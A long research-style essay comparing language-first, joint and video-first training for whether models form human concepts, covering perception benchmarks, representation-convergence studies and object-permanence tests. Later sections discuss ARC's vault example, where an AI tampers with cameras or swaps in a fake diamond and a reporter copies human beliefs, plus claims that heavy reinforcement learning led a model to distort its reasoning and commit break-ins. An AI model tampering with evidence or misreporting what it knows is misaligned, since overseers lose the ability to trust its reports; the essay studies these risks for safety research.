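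Money can also move quickly. CB Insights found that physical AI companies raised nearly twice as much in seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025. In October, PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI* page listed an $8.2 billion deal between the chipmaker AMD and World Labs, more than CB Insights' total for those seven months. Some researchers are moving too. Louis Castricato left a doctorate at Brown University after more than seven years of work on language models to found Overworld, which builds interactive game worlds. He told the Associated Press that what remains in language models is "just applications" (*Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, ABC News, 2026).

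The language-model companies could afford to change direction. Hiring people to record Goldberg's 100,000 years of robot data would cost about $17.5 billion in wages, or 8 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in six months. They evidently have better uses for the money for now. The commercial argument therefore supports language dominating the data for the next few years, but it would be much weaker if general-purpose robots began to bring in as much revenue as coding agents.

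### Mistakes with simple pictures

The best evidence against relying on language is that frontier models still misread pictures that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a set of mostly older models got wrong. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers gave one question from each group to four people, and at least three had to get it right.

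Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The top five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers also measured consistency by scoring how often a model would be right four times in a row. A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 33 percent on this measure, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of its answers avoid the mistake. When a model had to be right four times in a row on all four variants, the top five averaged 85.8 percent.

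Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31 percent, and miscounting, at 23 percent. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one attributed 72 percent to visual errors. Visual errors made up so much of the total partly because 58 percent of the questions include a picture. Even so, the figures imply that wrong answers were at least about twice as common on questions with pictures as on those without.

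Thinking for longer didn't help much with visual tasks either. On average, more reasoning raised the consistency score by about 30 points for logical deduction and 26 for following a procedure, but by only 2 for counting objects and 6 for reading text in pictures. A plausible reason is that a model can check a calculation by reworking it in words, but if it overlooked a mug in a picture, reworking the count in words won't reveal the missing mug.

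On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and procedures, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. One would expect this pattern if language training leaves out something that people get from looking at things.

The gap is closing fast, though. The table gives the percentage of question groups that each model got right every time.

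| Model | Mathematics and procedures | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra even scored slightly higher on vision than on the exam's questions about language and general reasoning (88.9 percent). Kelly and colleagues don't say what changed between versions, but more visual training data is one possibility.

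Other recent tests gave mixed results. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used 2,876 questions that people find easy, also found models consistently weak at perception. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on real scenes. It scored 94 percent on relations such as which object is closer, where people scored 87 percent, and 86 percent on whether things lie within a certain distance, where people scored 71 percent. In simulated scenes, people beat all the models that had no special training. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different sets of questions, but it shows that a model can be good at judging space and still miscount mugs.

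That combination fits Han's finding that reasoning carries over from text, while perception depends more on the encoder and visual training. The exam is therefore good evidence that language alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence that most training data should be video, because a better encoder or more still images might fix the same mistakes in a model trained first on text.

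## Do models trained without text form human concepts?

A model trained only on video, images or sensor readings has to form its own categories, because its data lacks the human categories built into language. It may still form concepts such as cup, dog and falling, if these are the best way to summarise what a camera records. Or it may form categories that people don't use.

### Why different learners might find the same concepts

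The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the first possibility the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that most high-level human concepts pick out parts of the physical world that can be summarised briefly. For example, from across a room, a pencil's position, direction, size and colour are nearly all that matters. The exact positions of its roughly 10²³ atoms have almost no effect at that distance.

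A set of slides by Wentworth, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, treats this as a condition on probabilities. In symbols, a summary f(X) of a system X is a good abstraction if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far away from X

Someone who knows only the summary can predict distant things as well as someone who knows every detail. For a gas, the summary is the few quantities in the gas law.

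The telephone theorem gives a reason to expect such summaries. If information passes along a very long chain, as in the children's game, each piece of it is eventually either passed on perfectly or lost. *Natural Abstractions*, a long critique that also includes the proofs, separates Wentworth's claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from his particular mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The claim could be true even if the account is wrong.

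The theorem describes the world, though, not the learners that the hypothesis is about. The meaning of "far away" depends on the scale at which a learner works. A model trained on microscope footage would gain little from representing pencils, and one trained on satellite images might never represent individual people.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that neural networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world alike as they get larger. It names the shared representation they approach after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. The paper gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions, which leaves less room for networks to differ.

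They also worked out an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Its measure of how similar two observations are then approaches

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

If forks appear in 2 percent of scenes, plates in 4 percent, and both in 1.6 percent, they occur together 20 times as often as chance would predict, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.0. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences will learn the same value if every scene has exactly one picture and one sentence.

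Real captions don't meet that condition, because one sentence fits many pictures and people who describe a dinner rarely mention the forks. The argument can still hold roughly. Huh and colleagues found that a model arranges colours in about the same layout whether it learns from which colours occur together in photographs or which colour words occur together in text. Both layouts resemble that of human colour perception.

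### Counting shared neighbours

Two models' representations can differ in length and in what each number stands for, so researchers can't compare them directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model represents as similar. They gave pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they found the k nearest pictures in the vision model and the k nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many of these matched.

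Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2.

| Item | Two nearest pictures | Two nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | Red barn, ambulance | Ambulance, tractor | 0.5 |
| Ambulance | Fire engine, tractor | Fire engine, tractor | 1 |
| Red barn | Fire engine, farmhouse | Farmhouse, tractor | 0.5 |
| Farmhouse | Red barn, tractor | Red barn, tractor | 1 |
| Tractor | Ambulance, fire engine | Red barn, farmhouse | 0 |

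The average is 0.6, only 0.1 above chance. Two models that picked neighbours at random would average 0.5, because each picks two of four candidates.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, so chance was about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models better, which is the main evidence for convergence. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. This is about 16 times chance, but the researchers left open whether it counts as strong agreement.

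### Scores for video

The score is low partly because a short caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with videos and 121 vision and language models. With one caption per video, the best image encoder scored about 0.21 from a single frame and 0.22 when the researchers averaged its output over eight frames. VideoMAEv2, a video model trained without text, scored highest. With more frames and ten captions by different people, the score came close to 0.4.

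The models were not retrained, so the two kinds had more in common than the first scores suggested. The curve that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their results still levels off at 0.41 for VideoMAEv2, however many frames and captions one adds.

The similarity between the video and language models seems to reflect the contents of a scene more than the order of events. In one test, the language models placed "A red circle appears after a blue circle" nearest to the sentence with the colours swapped, which uses the same words but means the opposite. In another, putting the events in the captions in the wrong order only modestly reduced the match with the videos. A video model's match with text predicted how well it judged depth and tracked whole objects, but was a poor predictor of how well it could follow a single point through a clip.

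### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. This affects measures that compare the whole layout of a representation, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), much more than counts of shared neighbours.

Longer lists of numbers are more likely to match by accident, and some lists in Huh's comparison were eight times as long as the number of examples. Deeper models also make accidental matches more likely, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 32 layers in one model and 24 in the other, they are picking the best of 768 comparisons.

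The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole analysis many times, and find the score τ that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score was below τ. In the five-item example, if more than one shuffle in twenty scored above 0.6, the apparent match would count as nothing.

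Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose steadily with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Large enough video encoders showed the same pattern.

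*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared only language models, reports that untrained models with random parameters had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained ones had 0.612. Some of the similarity between networks must therefore come from their common design, which is another reason to distrust raw scores.

Conclusions in this debate depend a good deal on the choice of measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the rival hypotheses rest on different measures, sample sizes and layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures that survive correction also compare something different from those that fail. The results therefore don't simply show that models agree on small scales and disagree on large ones.

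### Larger collections

A thousand Wikipedia pictures sample the world sparsely. If only three show cars, both models will put those three together because nothing else is close. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The share of matching pictures and captions among the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

The larger collection makes the test harder, because the ten nearest of 1,024 items are the nearest 1 percent, while the ten nearest of 15 million are fewer than one in a million. But in the larger collections, two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35 and 62 percent of their neighbours, while a vision model and a language model shared almost none. When the researchers widened the neighbourhood along with the collection, so that it always held the nearest 1 percent, the match between vision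 and language models stayed stable.

Vision models and language models sort things into similar broad groups but arrange the items within each group differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Longer captions made the arrangements more alike, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole difference. A smaller test with 100,000 videos showed the same pattern.

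Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the representations of better models still match those of vision models more closely. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, this trend had levelled off among recent models, but it partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. These results weaken the forecast that further scaling will bring the representations together, although the researchers varied only the language models and used only one family of vision models.

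A more basic limitation is that all these scores compare a vision model with a language model, so they don't directly measure how close either is to human concepts. Where the two disagree, the vision model may be closer to human perception, since people also notice details such as whether two cars face the same way. Huh and colleagues cite research in which people and neural networks agreed about visual similarity, even though the networks had not been trained to imitate human judgments.

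Shared neighbours also aren't enough to determine what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle in philosophy. If something in a model responds to dogs and also to foxes in fog, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or foggy fox" and always be right. Two models could have matching neighbours in either case. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires looking at what the model does with the representation.

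Evidence is scarcest for models that predict the results of actions, which would matter most if training moved to interaction data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence of representations in these models as largely unexplored.

### Object permanence

A more direct approach is to pick one human concept and test for it. Developmental psychologists do this with infants by showing them an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to V-JEPA, a model that predicts representations instead of pixels. Prediction error replaces looking time, and the model passes if its error is larger for the impossible clip than for the matching possible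 one.

The table shows results on three sets of clips, where guessing would score 50 percent. The object permanence figures come from a smaller V-JEPA model, which the researchers compared with untrained copies to account for cues in the clips that could give away the answer.

| | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest V-JEPA, all concepts | 98% | 66% | 62% |
| Smaller V-JEPA, object permanence | 85.7% | 70.7% | 72.1% |
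| Untrained networks, object permanence | 51.4% | 54.1% | 52.5% |

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two language models with vision, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with language models is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to ask them in words which clip was impossible, and both models date from 2024. The video model scored above 70 percent on every IntPhys concept even when trained on only 128 hours of different footage.

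The smaller V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on collisions, on solidity (objects can't pass through each other) or on whether objects keep their colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be rare in the training videos, or that a model may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

#### Later challenges

Two papers from late 2026 question whether a model's prediction error shows that it recognises impossible events. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In half the clips the ball stopped at the level of the platform, which is impossible over the hole. In the other half it kept falling, which is impossible over the platform. V-JEPA 2, the successor to Garrido's model, had the larger error for stopping in both settings,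 so its error depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether that motion was possible.

This could explain part of Garrido's results. A model whose error always rises when a falling object stops would do well on clips where an unsupported object hangs in the air, and badly on clips where one object passes through another. On GRASP, the smaller V-JEPA scored 98.1 percent on support and near chance on solidity. The models differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

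Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested permanence without relying on the size of the error. They hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and asked whether its prediction for the hidden region was closer to a world with the ball or to one without it. Right after the ball disappeared, the prediction was closer to the world with the ball in 92 percent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. For a ball that had stopped before it disappeared, the average was 41 percent, although simply copying the last visible frame would have given at least 97. (Infants expect hidden objects to persist at five months.)

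When a box closed over the ball, a simple classifier could tell from V-JEPA 2's encoder what was in the box at least 91 percent of the time for the next three and a half seconds. The part of the model that makes predictions hardly used this information.

The same model scored 84.2 percent on IntPhys. Xie and Alanwar briefly trained its predictor further on simulated balls in boxes. It then predicted that the ball would be in the box every time, and its score rose to 93.3 percent. But training on scenes in which nothing moved raised the score about as much, to 93.8 percent. A high score on IntPhys is therefore poor evidence that a model has the concept of a lasting object.

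Despite these results, video may still be able to teach object permanence. After further training on ordinary video, V-JEPA 2 kept track of hidden moving balls for more than a second. One of its three released sizes, though not the largest, did so without further training when the researchers hid most of the frame, as in its original training. The released models have a weak and patchy version of the concept, and how much of it models learn depends partly on how developers hide parts of the video during training.

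It is also unclear whether predicting representations instead of pixels makes the difference, as Garrido's comparison suggested. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers to detect impossible events from the internal representations of three video generators and four video encoders, using clips from *IntPhys 2* (2025). People are nearly perfect on these clips, but every model scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent, and the generators did about as well as the encoders.

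### Image models that learned without captions

The case for text-free training is stronger for categories than for physics. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two families of image encoders on the same 2 billion web images. One family, CLIP, learned to match images with their captions, while the other was trained on the images alone. They then froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model, trained that model to answer questions about images, and tested it on 16 sets of questions.

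Small CLIP models did better than small image-only models, but CLIP stopped improving at around 3 billion parameters. The image-only models kept improving, and from 5 billion parameters upwards their average score was higher than CLIP's. After training on 8 billion examples, the largest image-only model also matched CLIP at reading text and charts, where captions would seem to matter most.

An encoder can't support correct answers about dogs and wolves unless it represents the two differently. The image-only models must therefore represent most of the distinctions the questions depend on, which they learned without captions. But the language model supplied the words and could have done much of the sorting into human categories. The encoder only had to preserve the relevant differences in a form the language model could learn to use.

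The image-only models' training still involved some language. Many web images contain writing, and the models improved most at reading text and charts when the researchers gave them more such images. The method used to build the collection also selected images by matching their captions against a list of words. People photograph things they care about and usually have names for, so a model trained on their pictures may have picked up human categories from those choices. Footage from a fixed camera or readings from a machine's sensors would give a model much less help in learning those categories.

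A vision encoder trained without captions can evidently be about as useful as CLIP to a language model answering questions, yet organise its representations differently. In Huh's tests, CLIP models shared more nearest neighbours with language models than vision models trained without captions did.

### How readable are language models themselves?

A language model writes in human words, but the units inside it needn't correspond to human concepts, so it would be unfair to require that of video models. Anthropic (2023) described the then-standard view that many single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

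Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that view in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. If that holds for other models, researchers can inspect much of what a language model represents one neuron at a time.

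None of the video studies described here includes a similar count, so we can't say whether training on text makes a model's units easier to interpret. A neuron could also have one clear function that no human word describes, and a familiar concept could be spread over thousands of neurons.

### Everyday objects, social concepts and extra concepts

People who say that models converge on human concepts may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

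The evidence is strongest that models trained without text learn to distinguish the same everyday objects that people do. Vision and language models sort pictures into similar broad groups, even after correction for chance, and encoders trained only on images work as well as CLIP for answering ordinary questions. The evidence that models trained without text learn how objects behave is much weaker. Current video models are far better at telling objects apart than at keeping track of an object inside a container.

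The claim that models trained without text also learn abstract and social concepts is mostly untested. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they accept that two models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. Social concepts often depend on such information. A loan and a gift look the same on film, because the difference lies in what the people agreed. A video model could learn that people often hand over something small before they leave a shop with something large, but the camera can't record the agreement that makes this a purchase. Videos with sound would help, mainly because people in them talk, but the model would then be learning from language.

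The third claim is that such models have no important concepts beyond the human ones. High similarity scores couldn't establish this even if they existed, because a model can share every human category and also have others. There is also some evidence that vision models have structure that language models lack. Koepke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between vision and language models when they compared only the three strongest patterns of variation in each representation, but it fell to 0.55 as they added weaker patterns. The weaker patterns weren't noise, since each model used them consistently.

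Some of that extra structure, such as the pose of a car, is surely familiar to people. The tests can't show whether any of it would be strange to them, partly because researchers used only captioned pictures and videos, which a person or a language model had already put into words. A concept that applies only to things nobody describes, such as a pattern in a motor's vibrations, would not affect the score.

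## How alien would a model's concepts be under each way of training?

Concepts that people don't share cause trouble mainly when someone has to ask the model a question. A model may predict video very well using such concepts, but people can only question it in human words. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems honest and safe, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report it announced, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), works through the problem using an imaginary vault.

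### A diamond in a vault

The vault protects a diamond. A predictor takes in footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, such as locking a door or moving a robot arm, and predicts what the camera would show next. A search program tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage would look good to people. For some sequences, the footage would look good only because the actions would put a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens.

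The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. Developers could therefore add a second output, called a reporter, that turns the predictor's internal numbers into answers to questions. Suppose the predictor divides a room of 60 cubic metres into 60 million cubic-centimetre cells and tracks the material in each. It has no single number for "the diamond is in the room", but a short program can search the cells for diamond. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that makes this kind of conversion a direct translator.

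To train the reporter, developers might use 10,000 clips simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. A "human simulator" would work out what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer. It would do as well on these clips as the direct translator if people had labelled them all correctly. If people had mislabelled ten of them, it would match ten more labels than the direct translator, because it would copy their mistakes. The two would also give different answers later, when someone fakes the footage well enough to fool people. The direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would answer that it is still there.

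Extra cameras help, but a more elaborate plan could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a translator only has to define a few concepts, so the penalty favours the translator if the predictor is simple. As the predictor grows, the translation may get longer while the model of a person stays the same size, until the penalty favours the simulator instead.

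### Ontology mismatch

Translation was easy in this example because the 60 million cells were only a finer version of the human picture of a room. An ontology mismatch occurs when a predictor's concepts don't map neatly onto the concepts people use to ask questions. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the best available model of the vault has no concept of "diamond" or "robber". People could use such a model to predict footage, but not to tell what had happened in the room.

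They think it unlikely that an AI would reason about everything in terms of atoms or vibrating strings, though this is a convenient example. They also describe a system that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about a messy case in which the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and people have no good words for them. Their closest real example of this was large language models, because researchers could recognise some of the structure inside them but not much of the rest.

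All this shows that a mismatch is possible, but not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a remedy as soon as they can think of one case that defeats it. They were also unsure how much of the whole problem was due to mismatched concepts, and thought it could be 50 percent or 5 percent.

Another limitation of a predictor trained only on camera footage is that it needs to represent only what eventually affects the footage. If a glass copy sits on the pedestal and nobody ever examines it on camera, training does little to make the predictor distinguish glass from diamond, and a reporter can't translate knowledge the predictor doesn't have. Other sensors would help. A glass copy of the same size weighs nearly 30 percent less than the diamond, so training would encourage a system that could lift the stone to represent the difference.

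### Having a concept and having a word for it

A model having a concept is different from that concept being tied to a word. An infant can recognise a cup before learning what to call it, and a person blind from birth can use "turquoise" correctly without having seen the colour. Likewise, the vault's predictor might track the diamond perfectly while the reporter's word "diamond" refers to whatever would look like a diamond to a viewer.

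Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether words could be matched to a vision model's categories after training, without any labelled pictures. They used only how similar the categories are to one another in the vision model and how similar the words are to one another in a language model. In this invented example, the vision model has three groups of pictures and the language model has three words.

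| Groups of pictures | Similarity | Words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | Cat and dog | 0.70 |
| A and C | 0.20 | Cat and aeroplane | 0.15 |
| B and C | 0.10 | Dog and aeroplane | 0.05 |

For each way of assigning the words, we add up the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. If A is the cat, B the dog and C the aeroplane, the total is

(0.80 − 0.70)² + (0.20 − 0.15)² + (0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.015

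Swapping cat and dog gives a total of 0.035, and any assignment that makes A the aeroplane gives at least 0.8. The assignment with the lowest total is chosen, so the aeroplane is unmistakable, but telling the cat from the dog depends on small differences. With ten categories, there are about 3.6 million possible assignments.

The best results came from DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. For ten everyday categories, where chance was 10 percent, the method got 80 percent of the matches right in one collection of pictures and all of them in another. But people had already sorted those pictures into the ten categories. When a simple algorithm grouped the pictures in the first collection by how similar their representations were in the vision model, at most 51 percent ended up with the right word, and 37 percent did with the language model that had given 80 percent. Much of the earlier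 success therefore depended on people supplying the categories.

Accuracy also fell as the number of categories grew, even though Schnaus and colleagues chose sets on which the vision and language models agreed especially well. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021), usually did best on these larger sets. Its advantage over DINOv2 could come from the text or from the images, since the two models trained on different images.

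*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the training data from that of language supervision. It compares two networks of the same design trained on the same 10 million images, one with captions and one without.

| Test | With captions | Without captions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising general objects | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Telling models of car apart | 74.7% | 54.1% |
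| Telling species of bird apart | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Telling kinds of flower apart | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Questions that require reading text in pictures | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The researchers then looked at pairs of pictures that one network represented as similar and the other as different. The network trained with captions tended to represent pictures as similar if they showed the same type of object or the same writing, while the other was more sensitive to colour and style. But the two did about equally well on most kinds of questions about pictures once connected to a language model.

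So a network can contain the information people need but organise it around something they would consider secondary. Captions seem to help most with fine distinctions that people bother to name, such as car models, although the flowers don't fit that pattern. Ten million images is a small collection, and the much larger image-only models that Fan and colleagues trained caught up with CLIP at reading text. Scale may therefore reduce the other differences too, but Liu and colleagues couldn't test this.

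### Language-first training

A language model learns human categories along with words from the start of training. To predict sentences about owners, fakes and promises, it has to learn when people use those words. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this plausibly gives models human-like representations very early. He contrasts this with natural selection, which couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes because people had no such concept until recently. A language model already has the concept of honesty when developers begin to reward honest answers.

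Carlsmith adds that researchers often find recognisable concepts inside language models, but he admits that this evidence is selective, because people are more likely to notice concepts they already have.

*If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that human data make human concepts more salient to an AI but argues that this "doesn't help much". It compares this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce one act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still fail. This dispute, however, is about what an AI would want. Both sides accept that training on text teaches an AI human concepts, which is what matters for asking it questions.

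The vault example points to a less obvious drawback of training on text. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people write, which gives it most of what a human simulator needs. Penalizing complicated reporters would then do little good, since the complicated part, a model of what people believe, is already in the network. Christiano and colleagues warn that as language models surpass people, it may become unclear whether the models are expressing their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say. Language-first training therefore ties words closely to human usage, but it doesn't guarantee that the words match what the model relies on for other predictions.

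Training on text also doesn't limit a model to human concepts. The text includes tables of measurements, program logs and code, and a model may find regularities in them that nobody has named. It can learn concepts for these regularities without losing the familiar ones.

Heavy reinforcement learning may weaken the link between words and concepts. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers can steer a model towards the well-behaved part of what it learned in pretraining, but that enough training on very hard objectives may undo this. The model can learn to distort seemingly well-meaning thoughts to fit the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. A model trained this way might still use the word "authorised", but apply it to break-ins that no person would describe that way.

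Pachocki also reports that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning, so they may do less of that reasoning in words. The essay includes no measurements of how a model's concepts change and no comparison of text with video. Researchers have seen the wording of models' reasoning drift, but that could happen without any change in the concepts behind it. Carlsmith points out that up to late 2025, models had mostly misbehaved for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He still thinks it plausible that their motives would look quite alien if we understood them properly.

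### Joint training

A jointly trained model sees pictures of diamonds, reads captions that call them diamonds, and reads articles about jewellers who sell fakes. All three would help in the vault. Captions tie the word to an appearance. People usually caption what a thing looks like, so captions alone would probably teach a model to call a good fake a diamond, but the articles explain why it isn't one.

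Such models do connect the two kinds of data, as Tencent's experiment with blanked-out pictures showed, but the connection can be patchy. The Meta model that could not draw yellow objects could still connect the word "yellow" to the colour when answering questions about them. Many of the experts in Meta's larger models also specialised in either text or images.

In the vault example, the same kind of gap could produce a wrong answer even if the model isn't imitating human beliefs. The parts of the model that predict frames might keep track of the swapped diamond, while the parts that produce answers in words use only the current frame's appearance. Nobody has tested this in a joint model with anything as complicated as tampering. Researchers would have to check whether the frames the model can predict agree with its answers in words.

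### World-data-first training

Video models learn to distinguish many everyday objects, so a model trained this way would probably represent something like a diamond. It is less certain that the model would keep track of one. In a test much like the vault problem, with a ball in place of the diamond, V-JEPA 2's encoder retained what was in a closed box, but its predictor hardly used that information, so whether the model tracked the ball depends on which part is examined.

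Developers would then have to attach words to the model's concepts, and ordinary labelled clips don't fully determine what the words mean. If every clip labelled "the diamond is in the room" shows a diamond on the pedestal, the phrase could also mean "something sparkles on the pedestal" or "a viewer would think the diamond is there". To rule these out, developers need clips in which some of these statements are true and others false, and the labeller needs a way of knowing the truth besides watching the footage. For example, developers could have people secretly swap the diamond for a fake and then label the footage themselves.

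Christiano and colleagues find that this remedy helps only up to a point. A reporter that copies an ordinary viewer would fail on the staged swaps, but one that copies an ideal detective, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would pass. The second reporter would answer wrongly only when an AI tampered with the camera in a way that no person could understand, which is when an honest answer would matter most.

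One possible advantage of world-data-first training is that a human simulator would be harder to learn, because a model trained without text doesn't start with knowledge of what people would say. Footage of people talking and reacting would provide some of that knowledge, and adding a large amount of text later would provide most of the rest. The advantage is therefore likely to be small for any system that people can talk to easily.

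Social concepts are a bigger problem, since a camera can't record what people have agreed. Footage of the owner's courier taking the diamond out for cleaning may look just like footage of a thief dressed as a courier stealing it.

Moral concepts are further still from anything a camera records, because two people can agree about everything that happened and disagree about whether it was harmful. Labels would also have to cover unfamiliar cases. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith notes that AIs will probably have to apply concepts such as "harmless" and "honest" to decisions very different from the ones people face. A model trained on centuries of written argument about borderline cases has some basis for doing this, and much more than a model trained on a few thousand labelled clips, though no experiment has compared the two.

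### Could capability matter more than data?

All of this assumes that training data largely determine a model's concepts, which may be true only of weak models. Training rewards accurate prediction, whatever concepts the model uses, and human concepts suit brains that remember little and calculate slowly. A system without those limits may predict better with other concepts, whether it learns from text or from video. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where a network that only predicts a protein's shape may be far easier to train than one that can also explain it. Biologists might then have excellent predictions but little understanding of how the network makes them. Pachocki argues more generally that we can't assume machine intelligence will generalise as people do, because it comes from such a different process.

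As long as a model has to predict human writing, it will probably keep human concepts somewhere, because predicting text better requires a better grasp of what people mean by words like "stolen". But the model might use those concepts only to predict people, in which case it would be close to a human simulator.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that if "diamond" is an efficient summary of part of the world, a stronger predictor should keep the concept. This argument is most convincing for solid objects. It is much less convincing for "stolen", which is an efficient summary only for a model that needs to predict how people will react.

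Carlsmith questions whether a close match is necessary. Image classifiers make some mistakes no person would, such as misreading a slightly altered picture, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. By analogy, an AI with somewhat alien concepts could behave safely in the situations it actually meets. He concedes that alien concepts make its behaviour harder to predict in new situations, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives.

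A model's capability probably has more influence than its training data on whether it develops concepts that people lack. Capability matters much less for whether it has a concept like "stolen", because a model that hasn't learned about consent can't infer it from footage in which consent makes no visible difference. Training data also affect how hard it is to translate a model's concepts into human terms. If two models predict the vault's footage equally well, the one also trained on text about diamonds and thefts gives a reporter far more to start from.

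### The ways of training compared

In the table, E marks entries based mainly on experiments, and A marks entries based mainly on argument. Except for some of those on wording, the experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, and many used still images.

| Consideration | Language-first | Joint | World-data-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Broad groups resemble those of vision models (E) | Words and pictures of objects inform each other (E) | Broad groups resemble those of language models (E) |
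| Tie between words and concepts | Present from the start, but to human usage (A) | Present from the start, and images help predict words (E) | Added later; matching without labels works for a few categories (E) |
| Social and moral concepts | Likely, because people write about them (A) | Likely, for the same reason (A) | Least assured (A) |
| Knowledge that one part has and another doesn't use | Possible once developers add vision (A) | Found for colours (E) | Found for hidden objects (E) |
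| Risk that answers only copy what people would believe | High, because the model already predicts people (A) | High, for the same reason (A) | Lower until developers add much language (A) |
| Effect of heavy reinforcement learning | Wording drifts (E); concepts may drift too (A) | Probably similar (A) | Fewer ties to words to begin with (A) |
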